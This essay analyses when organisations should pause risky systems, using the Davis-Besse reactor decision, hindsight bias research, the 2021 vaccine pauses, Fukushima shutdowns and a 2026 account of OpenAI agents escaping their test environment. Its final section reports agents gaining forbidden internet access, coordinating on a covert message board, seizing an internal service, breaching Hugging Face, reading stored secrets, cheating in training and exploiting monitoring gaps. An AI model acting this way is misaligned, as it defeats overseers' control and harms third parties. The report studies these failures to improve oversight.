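GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant that might be unsafe. Staff instead used guidance for deciding whether to let an operator change its licence. That guidance lists five principles: the plant meets the regulations, keeps several layers of protection, keeps adequate safety margins, adds little risk of core damage and monitors the results. It does not explain how to weigh these principles or what to do if a plant fails some of them. When staff briefed the commissioners' aides on 30 November, they said that four of the five principles, all but the one about risk, were not explicitly met.

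The risk estimate had four steps:

1. A nozzle would eject about once in 50 years of operation.
2. An ejection would lead to core damage about once in 370 times.
3. Running without an inspection therefore added a risk of core damage of about 54 in a million per year.
4. Over seven weeks, or 13% of a year, this came to 7 in a million, which staff rounded down to 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000.

Under the guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a licence change that raised a plant's risk by 10 in a million or more per year. The estimated increase of 54 in a million was more than five times that limit and would roughly double the plant's existing risk.

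In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) said that 54 in a million was only an intermediate step, because nobody had considered running the plant for a whole year without an inspection. Averaged over the year, seven weeks of extra risk came to about 5 in a million, which was within the limit. GAO's consultants compared this to a driver who does 100 miles per hour for a tenth of the time, keeps the car in a garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10.

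The NRC's figure fairly measures the total risk from a short delay, but it is a poor test of whether a plant is safe to run, because almost any danger would pass if it were brief enough. The plant also passed only narrowly. Staff first put the chance of a nozzle ejection at 3.4% a year, then lowered it to 2%, which they later explained only as a switch to a "best estimate". Without that change and the rounding, the risk over seven weeks is about 12 in a million, so the plant would have failed even by the NRC's method.

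The consultants mainly criticized the estimate for ignoring corrosion, the danger that turned out to matter most. Staff also had not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the number of questionable value.

If the estimate was right, letting the plant run was defensible on cost. Suppose seven idle weeks would have cost $30 million. At a risk of 1 in 200,000, shutting down to prevent core damage would have been worthwhile only if the damage would have cost at least $6 trillion. A nozzle ejection without core damage, at odds of 1 in 400, would have had to cost about $12 billion to justify the shutdown by itself. If corrosion made core damage 100 times as likely as the staff thought, a loss of $60 billion would have been enough. The decision therefore depended on how reliable the NRC's estimate was, which the staff had not calculated.

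### The inspector general's findings

Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC could properly consider the operator's costs, since one of its official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records that confirmed or refuted Bell's conclusion, partly because staff had kept no record of the meeting where they voted.

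Bell also wrote that the NRC "appears to have informally established an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof". The regulations allowed the NRC to act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run safely. Yet many staff told Bell's investigators that they would not act without absolute proof that a plant had broken a rule. One senior official said the agency tried to make sure it would win in court.

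GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get such proof only by shutting the plant down for an inspection. *Columbia*'s engineers faced the same problem when they requested photographs.

Staff also had trouble defending the deadline. The commissioners' aides asked why running on 5 January would be more dangerous than running on 31 December, and staff had no good answer. The same question could be used to reject any deadline. The danger already existed before 31 December, but staff had let the reactors run until then to make the inspections easier to arrange. The better question was whether Davis-Besse had a good reason for needing even longer.

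### The Commission's reply

The commissioners unanimously rejected most of Bell's findings. Meserve (2003), writing as the agency's chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, set out their case. The NRC had asked for the inspections because its own staff were worried about safety. Its request had always allowed an operator to justify a later date, and FirstEnergy had done so. The relevant experts had unanimously agreed that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running until 16 February, and Bell had not challenged their technical assessment. The NRC had drafted the order as a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later date.

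The inspection also supported the staff's predictions, since the cracks were of the expected sizes and types and none was an immediate hazard. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the decision because of the cavity, which nobody at the NRC had known about. He also denied that an order required absolute proof. Staff would have needed to show that there was a leak to accuse FirstEnergy of breaking the rule against leaks, but they had drafted the order on other grounds. Meserve conceded only that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they and FirstEnergy understood the safety measures the same way.

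Much of this is persuasive. The staff had analysed the danger they were worried about, and they were right about the cracks. GAO criticised the process but did "not necessarily question the decision" itself. But the experts were unanimous only on the second vote. The new safety measures also added little. One official called them "window dressing". Staff expected the largest reduction in risk to come from an operator dedicated to emergency cooling, but that operator turned out to have other duties as well.

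The staff did not know about the cavity, but the NRC had known for years that boric acid could corrode reactor steel. It had asked operators to set up corrosion programs in 1988, and industry tests had found corrosion rates of about four inches a year. In 2000 a FirstEnergy engineer showed an NRC inspector at the plant a photograph of rust-coloured streaks on the vessel head. The inspector did not see their importance or pass the information on. The NRC replied that it had to rely on operators for complete information, and that FirstEnergy's account of the vessel head did not match what investigators later found.

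The NRC also argued that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. Even so, the reactor ran for seven more weeks with only a thin lining holding in the coolant. In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis suggesting that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, an inspection in December might have caught the leak before it did much damage. But FirstEnergy commissioned the analysis for an insurance dispute, which is a reason for caution.

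### Which standard would have closed the plant

Laws that let an authority stop a dangerous activity differ in what must be proved, who must prove it, and how strong the proof must be. Under an "imminent hazard" test, the authority must prove, roughly, that a danger could cause serious harm before ordinary procedures can deal with it. "Preponderance of the evidence" means only that a claim must be shown to be more likely true than not, so its effect depends on the claim. "Reasonable assurance of safety" puts the burden on the operator, because the activity stops if the assurance is missing.

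| What the rule requires | Evidence in November 2001 | Would it have closed the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute proof of a leak | No direct evidence | No |
| An imminent hazard | About a 1 in 400 chance of a nozzle ejection by 16 February | Probably not |
| An accident by 16 February is more likely than not | The same 1 in 400 | No |
| A leak is more likely than not | Cracks at all six similar reactors, and an estimate of one to nine leaking nozzles | Yes, if the NRC enforced its rule against leaks |
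| Reasonable assurance of safety | No recent inspection of all the nozzles | Yes, on the draft order's reasoning |

A hazard can count as imminent even if the chance of harm is below 50%. US workplace safety law, for example, covers dangers that "could reasonably be expected" to kill or seriously injure someone before normal enforcement could remove them. A 1 in 400 chance would probably still be too low. The cavity would have made a much stronger case, but the regulator did not yet know about it.

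The case for a leak easily meets the preponderance standard. Even if the expected number of leaking nozzles was only one, the chance of at least one leak was about 63%, assuming that nozzles leak independently. If the expected number was nine, a leak was almost certain. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles and required the plant to shut down within 30 hours of identifying any. The NRC took this to mean a confirmed leak, whereas a civil court can accept indirect evidence as proof. Even proof of a leak might not have led to a shutdown order, because the NRC did not ordinarily suspend a licence over a broken rule unless the operator had broken it wilfully and failed to correct the problem.

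The NRC's standard was reasonable assurance, and people applied it in two ways. The draft order required assurance that the nozzles were free of defects, which FirstEnergy could not give without an inspection. The staff who accepted the February date wanted assurance that no serious accident would happen before then, and they thought their analysis provided it. The draft order's version fits the rules better, because they require a sound, leak-tight reactor and not just a low chance of an accident. But the standard could support either decision on nearly the same evidence, so much depended on how the person applying it framed the question.

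The NRC may not have needed to meet any legal standard. FirstEnergy's president told Bell's investigators that, shortly before the draft order went to the commissioners, he had offered to shut the plant down by 31 December if the staff remained unconvinced. He said a phone call would be enough. The head of the reactor office confirmed that the company had offered to stop without an order.

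## Needless pauses and judging decisions in hindsight

If workers at Davis-Besse had found a sound vessel head, the NRC's decision to let the reactor run for seven extra weeks would have looked sensible, and few people outside the industry would know about it. *Challenger*, *Columbia* and the 737 MAX are also famous because continuing ended badly, so such cases may reveal little about organizations in general.

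### What accident files leave out

Imagine 1,000 similar warnings across an industry, 990 of them false. Managers pause after 600 of them.

| | Paused | Kept running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real fault** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **False alarm** | 592 | 398 | 990 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Managers paused for eight of the ten real faults, and made 74 needless pauses for each fault they caught. Suppose the two real faults they left running both cause disasters. Someone who studies only disasters sees two cases in which managers heard a warning and carried on, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that managers ignore warnings.

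The managers may even have been right both times. About 1.3% of the warnings they paused for were real, compared with 0.5% of those they ran through. That is roughly what good judgement would produce if the threshold for stopping were 1%, but if it were 0.1%, they should have paused every time. The two disasters don't show whether the managers judged well, because they would look the same under either threshold.

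Courts have the same problem. Hastie and Viscusi point out in *What Juries Can't Do Well* that an accident trial samples only one of the four possible combinations of precaution and outcome, the one in which someone took too few precautions and harm followed.

The organizations in the famous cases also stopped at other times. Forty days before *Challenger*'s last launch, NASA halted a countdown for *Columbia* 14 seconds before liftoff because a hydraulic unit on a booster seemed to be running too fast. According to NASA's launch archive, the reading was false. The NRC had agreed on dates with every operator it asked about cracked nozzles except the operator of Davis-Besse.

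Selection bias undermines claims about how often organizations wrongly continue, but it has much less effect on findings about how a particular decision was made. Robert Lund believed he had to prove the boosters would fail. That belief would have been a poor basis for launching even if *Challenger* had returned safely.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Israeli students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four outcomes. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

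Fischhoff randomly attached different endings to four stories, so most endings were false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. An outcome can be evidence about how likely it was, so some increase may be reasonable. But in a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones.

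In Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 76 students considered whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. Of those who judged in advance, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who learned that a flood had followed, 57% said the city should have hired one, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). Instructions that warned students about hindsight made no significant difference.

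Hastie and Viscusi asked 277 members of the public and 95 judges about a freight railroad that a safety agency had ordered to halt trains until it improved a stretch of track. When no accident had happened yet, 33% of the public would have kept the order in place. When the railroad had legally carried on and an accident had followed, 67% wanted it to pay punitive damages, even though these require recklessness and not just a mistake. The figures for judges were 15% and 25%. Exxon helped fund the research. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert disputes the case against juries that Hastie and Viscusi built on it.

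Outcome bias is different because it can affect people who know exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Most of the students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a large effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations.

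Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can fairly count as evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. After an accident inquiry has published the memos, critics can mostly find this out. A fair critic would then judge the decision by the information people had at the time, such as Boisjoly's July 1985 memo, the FAA's projection of 15 crashes or the NRC's draft order. The cavity at Davis-Besse doesn't count, because the NRC did not know about it.

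Outcome bias also makes people judge pauses too harshly. In the table, 592 of the 600 pauses would look foolish afterwards, while 398 of the 400 decisions to continue would look wise. Managers who learn from those reactions will pause less often. Outcome bias is therefore a reason both to judge the managers in famous accidents less harshly and to expect too few pauses.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

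In March 2021, European regulators had to decide whether to pause the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. According to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022), the European Medicines Agency had reports of 30 people with blood clots among about 5 million who had received the vaccine, no more than it would expect in the general population. The World Health Organization advised countries to continue using it.

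Twenty-one of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area paused anyway. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that most resumed about a week later, after the agency announced on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Denmark and Norway never resumed.

These countries all faced much the same unclear warning about a vaccine, and they weren't chosen for study because an accident had happened, so they are better evidence than a list of disasters. Their decisions don't fit a general bias towards carrying on. But continuing a vaccination campaign, unlike leaving a reactor running, requires a new act with every injection, and pausing it means doing nothing. Omission bias therefore favours a pause, just as it made people in Ritov and Baron's experiments reluctant to vaccinate.

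The warning pointed to a real danger. The total number of clots was unremarkable, but the concern was a rare and dangerous combination of clots and low blood platelets. In April, 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly compared restricted the vaccine for younger people.

Pausing vaccination could also cause deaths. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (2021) used a rough epidemic model of France and Italy. It estimated that missed injections would cause at least ten times as many deaths as clots would, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The gap was larger when the pause was longer or the virus was spreading faster.

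The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from 13 to 23 April 2021, after six women developed clots in the brain. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report that doctors had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome, three of them fatal, among nearly 8 million doses by 21 April. The government's vaccine advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume. In their model, six months of vaccination at half the earlier rate prevented between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths and caused 26 cases of the syndrome.

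The same model gives a rough upper estimate of the deaths the pause may have caused. Ten days at the full rate would have meant about 1.1 million injections. If none of those people ever got any vaccine, between 65 and 160 of them or their contacts would have died, and the pause would have avoided about three clotting cases. If they waited ten days or took another vaccine, far fewer would have died.

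In return, the pause gave officials time to investigate. Doctors also learned not to treat these clots with heparin, a standard blood thinner, but health officials gave that advice on the day the pause began and could have given it without a pause. Officials could also have paused the vaccine only for women under 50, who were 13 of the 15 patients. According to the model, the vaccine would prevent six deaths per million doses among women of that age and 394 among older women.

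### Whether the pauses scared people off

Critics of the pauses feared lasting damage to public confidence. Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not, and estimated that first-dose uptake rose by about 0.5 percentage points less in those that paused. The difference was not statistically significant, but its *p*-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the effect could still be substantial. People in countries that kept vaccinating also heard about the pauses, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

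*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) avoided that second problem by comparing weeks instead of countries. Hesitancy across the EU rose by four points in the week after the suspensions, and most of the effect was brief. The rise came from people with low trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted.

American studies disagree more sharply. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within days. This drop need not have reduced vaccination overall, because Americans could choose two other vaccines. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, found that hesitancy among unvaccinated people was already rising by 0.7 points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off.

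*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, however, estimates that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. It compares actual vaccinations with a model of how the rollout would have continued without the pause. If the model overestimates how long it would have taken to run out of willing people, the estimate will include a slowdown that was coming anyway. COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no evidence that the pause changed people's intentions, which supports that explanation. The figure of 11 million therefore looks too high, though none of these studies can show that the effect was zero.

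The harm was probably greater where people had no alternative. A PLOS blog post argues that a pause in South Africa in April did serious harm because vaccines there were so scarce, though its author found no study that measured the consequences.

### The shutdowns after Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi disaster in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one by one, many for routine inspections, and their operators then could not get approval to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Apart from two that ran for a little over a year, all stayed off until August 2015. Action bias may have encouraged the first shutdowns, since stopping something is a normal response to a disaster. Once the reactors were off, status quo bias favoured keeping them off.

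After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people used less heating as a result, which caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The data covered 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total was about 4,500 deaths.

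Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors killed more people, through higher electricity prices, than the accident itself. But the benefit of stopping them was a lower chance of another accident. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and other after-effects of the disaster, and one widely cited estimate adds about 130 eventual deaths from cancer. To offset the 4,500 deaths from higher prices, the shutdown would have had to prevent about two more such accidents in four years. That seems unlikely, though a worse accident near Tokyo could have displaced far more people.

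Researchers also disagree about why people died. *Energy Saving May Kill* (Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, 2023) links extra deaths mainly to very hot days, when people followed government appeals to use less air conditioning. If so, Japan could have avoided some of the deaths without restarting a reactor, for example by telling elderly people to ignore the appeals.

Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that pollution from the coal plants that replaced them killed about 1,100 people a year, and put the total social cost at $12 billion a year. Their 2022 version lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. These figures depend on what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, including how much wind and solar power it would have built. They are also for permanent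 closures, and a short pause would have done much less harm.

People who call for pausing a system should count what its users would lose and say what evidence would end the pause. The same applies to the 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models.

### Rates of false alarms

Some fields do record warnings that came to nothing:

- **Tornadoes:** About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings.
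- **Hospitals:** A 2013 review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk put the share of false alarms from patient monitors at between 72% and 99%. Staff often learn to tune them out.
- **Aircraft:** David Blake of the FAA (2000) counted about 200 false smoke alarms in cargo holds for every real one. Crews usually land as soon as they can anyway.

A high share of needless pauses does not prove that people pause too often. If an emergency landing costs $100,000 and ignoring a real fire costs $1 billion, landing is right whenever the chance of a fire exceeds 1 in 10,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher, so airlines seem right to have made landing the routine response.

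Comparable figures for reactor shutdowns, product recalls and fleet groundings are hard to find. Recalls usually follow a confirmed defect, so few are needless. That could mean manufacturers investigate well or wait for too much proof.

### What would establish a general bias

A convincing study would start with every warning in an industry, recorded as it arrived, along with the estimated chance of a fault and the harm each kind of mistake could do. Researchers would then need to determine which warnings pointed to real faults. That is easy after a pause, when someone usually inspects the system, but much harder when the system keeps running. Researchers would need to inspect a random sample of the systems that kept running, including ones that never caused trouble.

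Close calls show most clearly whether managers pause too often or too rarely. Suppose managers should pause when the chance that a warning is real exceeds 1%. If 5% of the warnings they narrowly decided to run through are real, they are running too often. If only 0.2% of the warnings they narrowly decided to pause for are real, they are pausing too often. Averages across all pauses can mislead, because a few obvious faults can make pauses look well judged even when managers handle doubtful warnings badly.

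Such a study would also have to be large. In the invented table, managers kept the system running through 400 warnings, two of which were real. The 95% range for the underlying rate of real warnings is about 0.06% to 1.8%. Because that range includes 1%, even complete records of 1,000 warnings would not show whether the managers had correctly applied a 1% threshold.

Even a clear excess of missed faults could come from incentives or honest misjudgement. To isolate status quo bias, researchers could look for an industry-wide warning that arrives when some plants are running and others happen to be off for maintenance. If a regulator lets the running plants continue but requires similar idle plants to pass an inspection before restarting, and the cost of stopping doesn't explain the difference, the regulator is favouring whatever state each plant was already in.

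## Frontier AI in 2026: OpenAI's pauses and the restriction on Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, so readers can judge each decision by what OpenAI's staff had seen at the time.

The agents were AI models that could run code and use other software. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Most of the agents that broke in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

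The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI had an interest in how the report made it look, although outside advisers checked the main findings.

| Date | What staff had seen | Who knew | What a stop would interrupt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using an improvised message board and getting disallowed internet access | An internal team | Some training of research models | No recorded decision |
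| 27 June | Agents using the message board and moving through the internal network | Security responders and on-call staff | One ExploitGym run | Continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Incident leaders, who did not know about the message board | Cybersecurity tests | Stop, then resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Security responders | All ExploitGym runs | Stop |

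It is unclear who could have ordered a stop in May or June. Responders took the shared service offline on 5 July and began stopping runs on 19 July, so they had some authority by then. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity after such an incident, which suggests its staff did not always know.

### The first sightings in May

OpenAI traced the trouble to 8 May, when an agent without internet access got a task that depended on online files. The agent tried to get online and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed around that time.

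One team at OpenAI knew this in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats what that team knew as something OpenAI knew.

The research models had no customers, so a stop in May would mainly have meant idle computers and delayed research. OpenAI could also have kept training and cut network access for the runs that did not need it. Its account does not describe anyone weighing these options. The most likely explanation is that nobody realized there was a decision to make. The account contains no sign of a manager protecting a deadline, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer that.

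OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had become more common as the run went on. CUSUM might have detected a gradual rise like this, but OpenAI made these measurements only after the break-in. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

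### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The responders had confirmed that the activity was real but were still unsure how serious it was. In ExploitGym, models attack software, and a test like that sets off many harmless alerts in normal operation. OpenAI was also used to models cheating, much as NASA had become used to damaged O-rings. However, OpenAI meant agents in separate runs to work alone, and its internal network was not part of the test.

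A closer look would probably have shown that the problem was serious. The evening before, agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service and created accounts on it. Responders found an unauthorized account when they examined the service on 5 July. They might have found it eight days earlier if they had stopped the run and checked the service then.

A rough calculation shows that even a small chance of preventing the later pause would have justified stopping on 27 June. OpenAI later paused important training for two weeks, partly because of the break-in. Suppose stopping had delayed ExploitGym by two days, and a day of that test was worth a tenth as much as a day of the paused training. OpenAI would have lost the equivalent of 0.2 days of training, compared with 14 days in the later pause. Stopping was then the better choice if it had more than about a 1.4% chance of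 preventing that pause. Counting the harm to Hugging Face would lower this threshold further.

The one-tenth is a guess, and nobody in June could have known how long the later pause would be. OpenAI also had a second reason for that pause, so the break-in caused only part of it. If it caused half, the threshold would still be under 3%.

The decision to continue therefore looks like a mistake, even without hindsight. Misjudgement is the most natural explanation, because an attack during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as part of the test. Status quo bias may also have contributed. One way to check would be to ask the on-call staff whether they would have started a new run that day if they had expected its agents to behave like this. Incentives are harder to assess because OpenAI has not said what the staff stood to lose by stopping the run.

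### The two-day stop in July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents made the shared service fail. Staff repairing it the next day discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' login details and fixed the flaw. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

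The failed service had already interrupted the work, so someone had to deliberately restart the tests. Neither omission bias nor a simple attachment to the current state explains the restart well, although people may have thought of running the tests as the normal state. The incident leaders seem to have believed that the problem was an ordinary security flaw and that they had fixed it. Resuming was reasonable given what they knew.

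OpenAI's staff collectively knew more than its incident leaders did. The team that noticed the internet access in May and the responders who handled the June alert had each seen agents communicating. Together, their observations suggested that agents were sharing what they learned and would keep looking for ways out, so closing one route would not be enough.

The July stop also makes it less certain that stopping in June would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests for about two days, and agents still reached Hugging Face within a week. A pause gives people time to investigate, but they have to ask the right question. In July the responders found out how agents had taken over the service, but not why so many agents were trying to. A June investigation would at least have started with people who knew about the message board.

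OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Removing them would have been much less disruptive than stopping the test. The 93% figure wasn't available in June, but OpenAI could have known that many tasks had never been solved.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The appeal to hindsight is a little generous to OpenAI, because its own staff saw the signals of May and June when they happened. On 29 September, The New York Times reported on employees' warnings and executives' replies to them. If executives had heard specific concerns about containment before July, lost information would explain less of what happened, and incentives or bias would explain more. General complaints about the pace of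 work would be much weaker evidence.

### The alert that stopped the tests

Between 10 and 13 July, agents used login details they had found online to get further into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

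OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping runs at 17:37. On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely.

The same kind of monitoring produced this alert and the one in June, and staff traced both to the same test. This time they stopped the test before they had any evidence of a link to Hugging Face. They had more reason to stop it because the signs of a takeover were stronger and the July outage had already shown what agents could do. The stop is a good example of acting on incomplete evidence when continuing could be much worse than pausing.

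It still took more than five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems and gained control of more machines. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because responders first had to work out which activity had set off the alert.

Stopping the test did not stop the model either. OpenAI shut down all known work with that family of research models by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An organization that can't quickly find every running copy of a model may think it has paused the model when it hasn't.

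### The two-week training pause

In late July OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company described the pause on 18 August, but smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

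OpenAI cited the break-in and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach "Critical", a danger level defined in the company's safety framework. It paused because its safeguards might not be good enough if Astra tried to escape or attack someone, though it had not shown that Astra would. This put much of the burden of proof on anyone arguing to continue.

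OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but published no total. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that it was still holding back Astra's release in late August. The new monitoring also used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using.

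Good judgement seems the best explanation for this pause, since OpenAI had just learned that its safeguards could fail badly and that a more capable model was coming. But its incentives had also changed. OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents had attacked another company, so a second attack would have hurt its reputation far more than a delay. The pause therefore does not show that the company had come to value caution for its own sake.

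OpenAI also introduced a new rule for when monitoring indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, responders confirmed that the activity was real, but the run continued.

The rule sets a high standard of proof for continuing and makes the default explicit. It will cause needless pauses, because some false alarms take more than half an hour to explain. If these pauses were frequent, staff would have a reason to weaken the monitoring or to declare alerts false too quickly.

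### The September escape

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI had meant to keep offline contacted a public chatbot while working on a search task. Kahn notes that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards in August.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the manual shutdown came about two hours too late.

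Neither bias nor incentives caused the automatic shutdown to fail, but the slow manual stop is harder to explain. Staff may have assumed that the automatic system had worked, in which case having it made them less likely to check. An automatic shutdown needs a second signal that confirms the run has ended, and someone whose job is to act if that signal does not arrive.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, covering training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models. Instead of resuming training of the model involved, the company planned a new run with changes meant to improve the model's behaviour. The pause followed one query to a chatbot, which revealed a gap in safeguards that OpenAI had recently strengthened. More dangerous behaviour could have used the same gap, so there was a reason to stop so much work even though the response may look excessive.

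The full extent of the problem was unclear. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI was also finding older incidents in its records. In one, from June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Nobody had looked as thoroughly for incidents in earlier runs, so the lack of reported incidents before the summer was poor evidence that those runs had been safe.

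### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after trying to break its own defences. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had blocked the training environment's access to the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

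This was much better evidence than the company had when it resumed testing on 7 July. In July staff had fixed a flaw that agents had already used, but in September they also searched for flaws that no agent had used yet. The search's findings included new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

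Finding flaws shows that a search can detect them, but also that there may be more. If a round of testing catches 80% of flaws and finds ten, there were probably 12 or 13, so two or three would remain after OpenAI fixed the ten. A second round that found nothing would be much more reassuring than the first round and its repairs, provided it used agents at least as capable as the models in training. A weaker agent might miss a route that a stronger one would find.

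OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

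On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards, so the statement did not commit it to producing one before the restart three days later.

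### The June restriction on Anthropic

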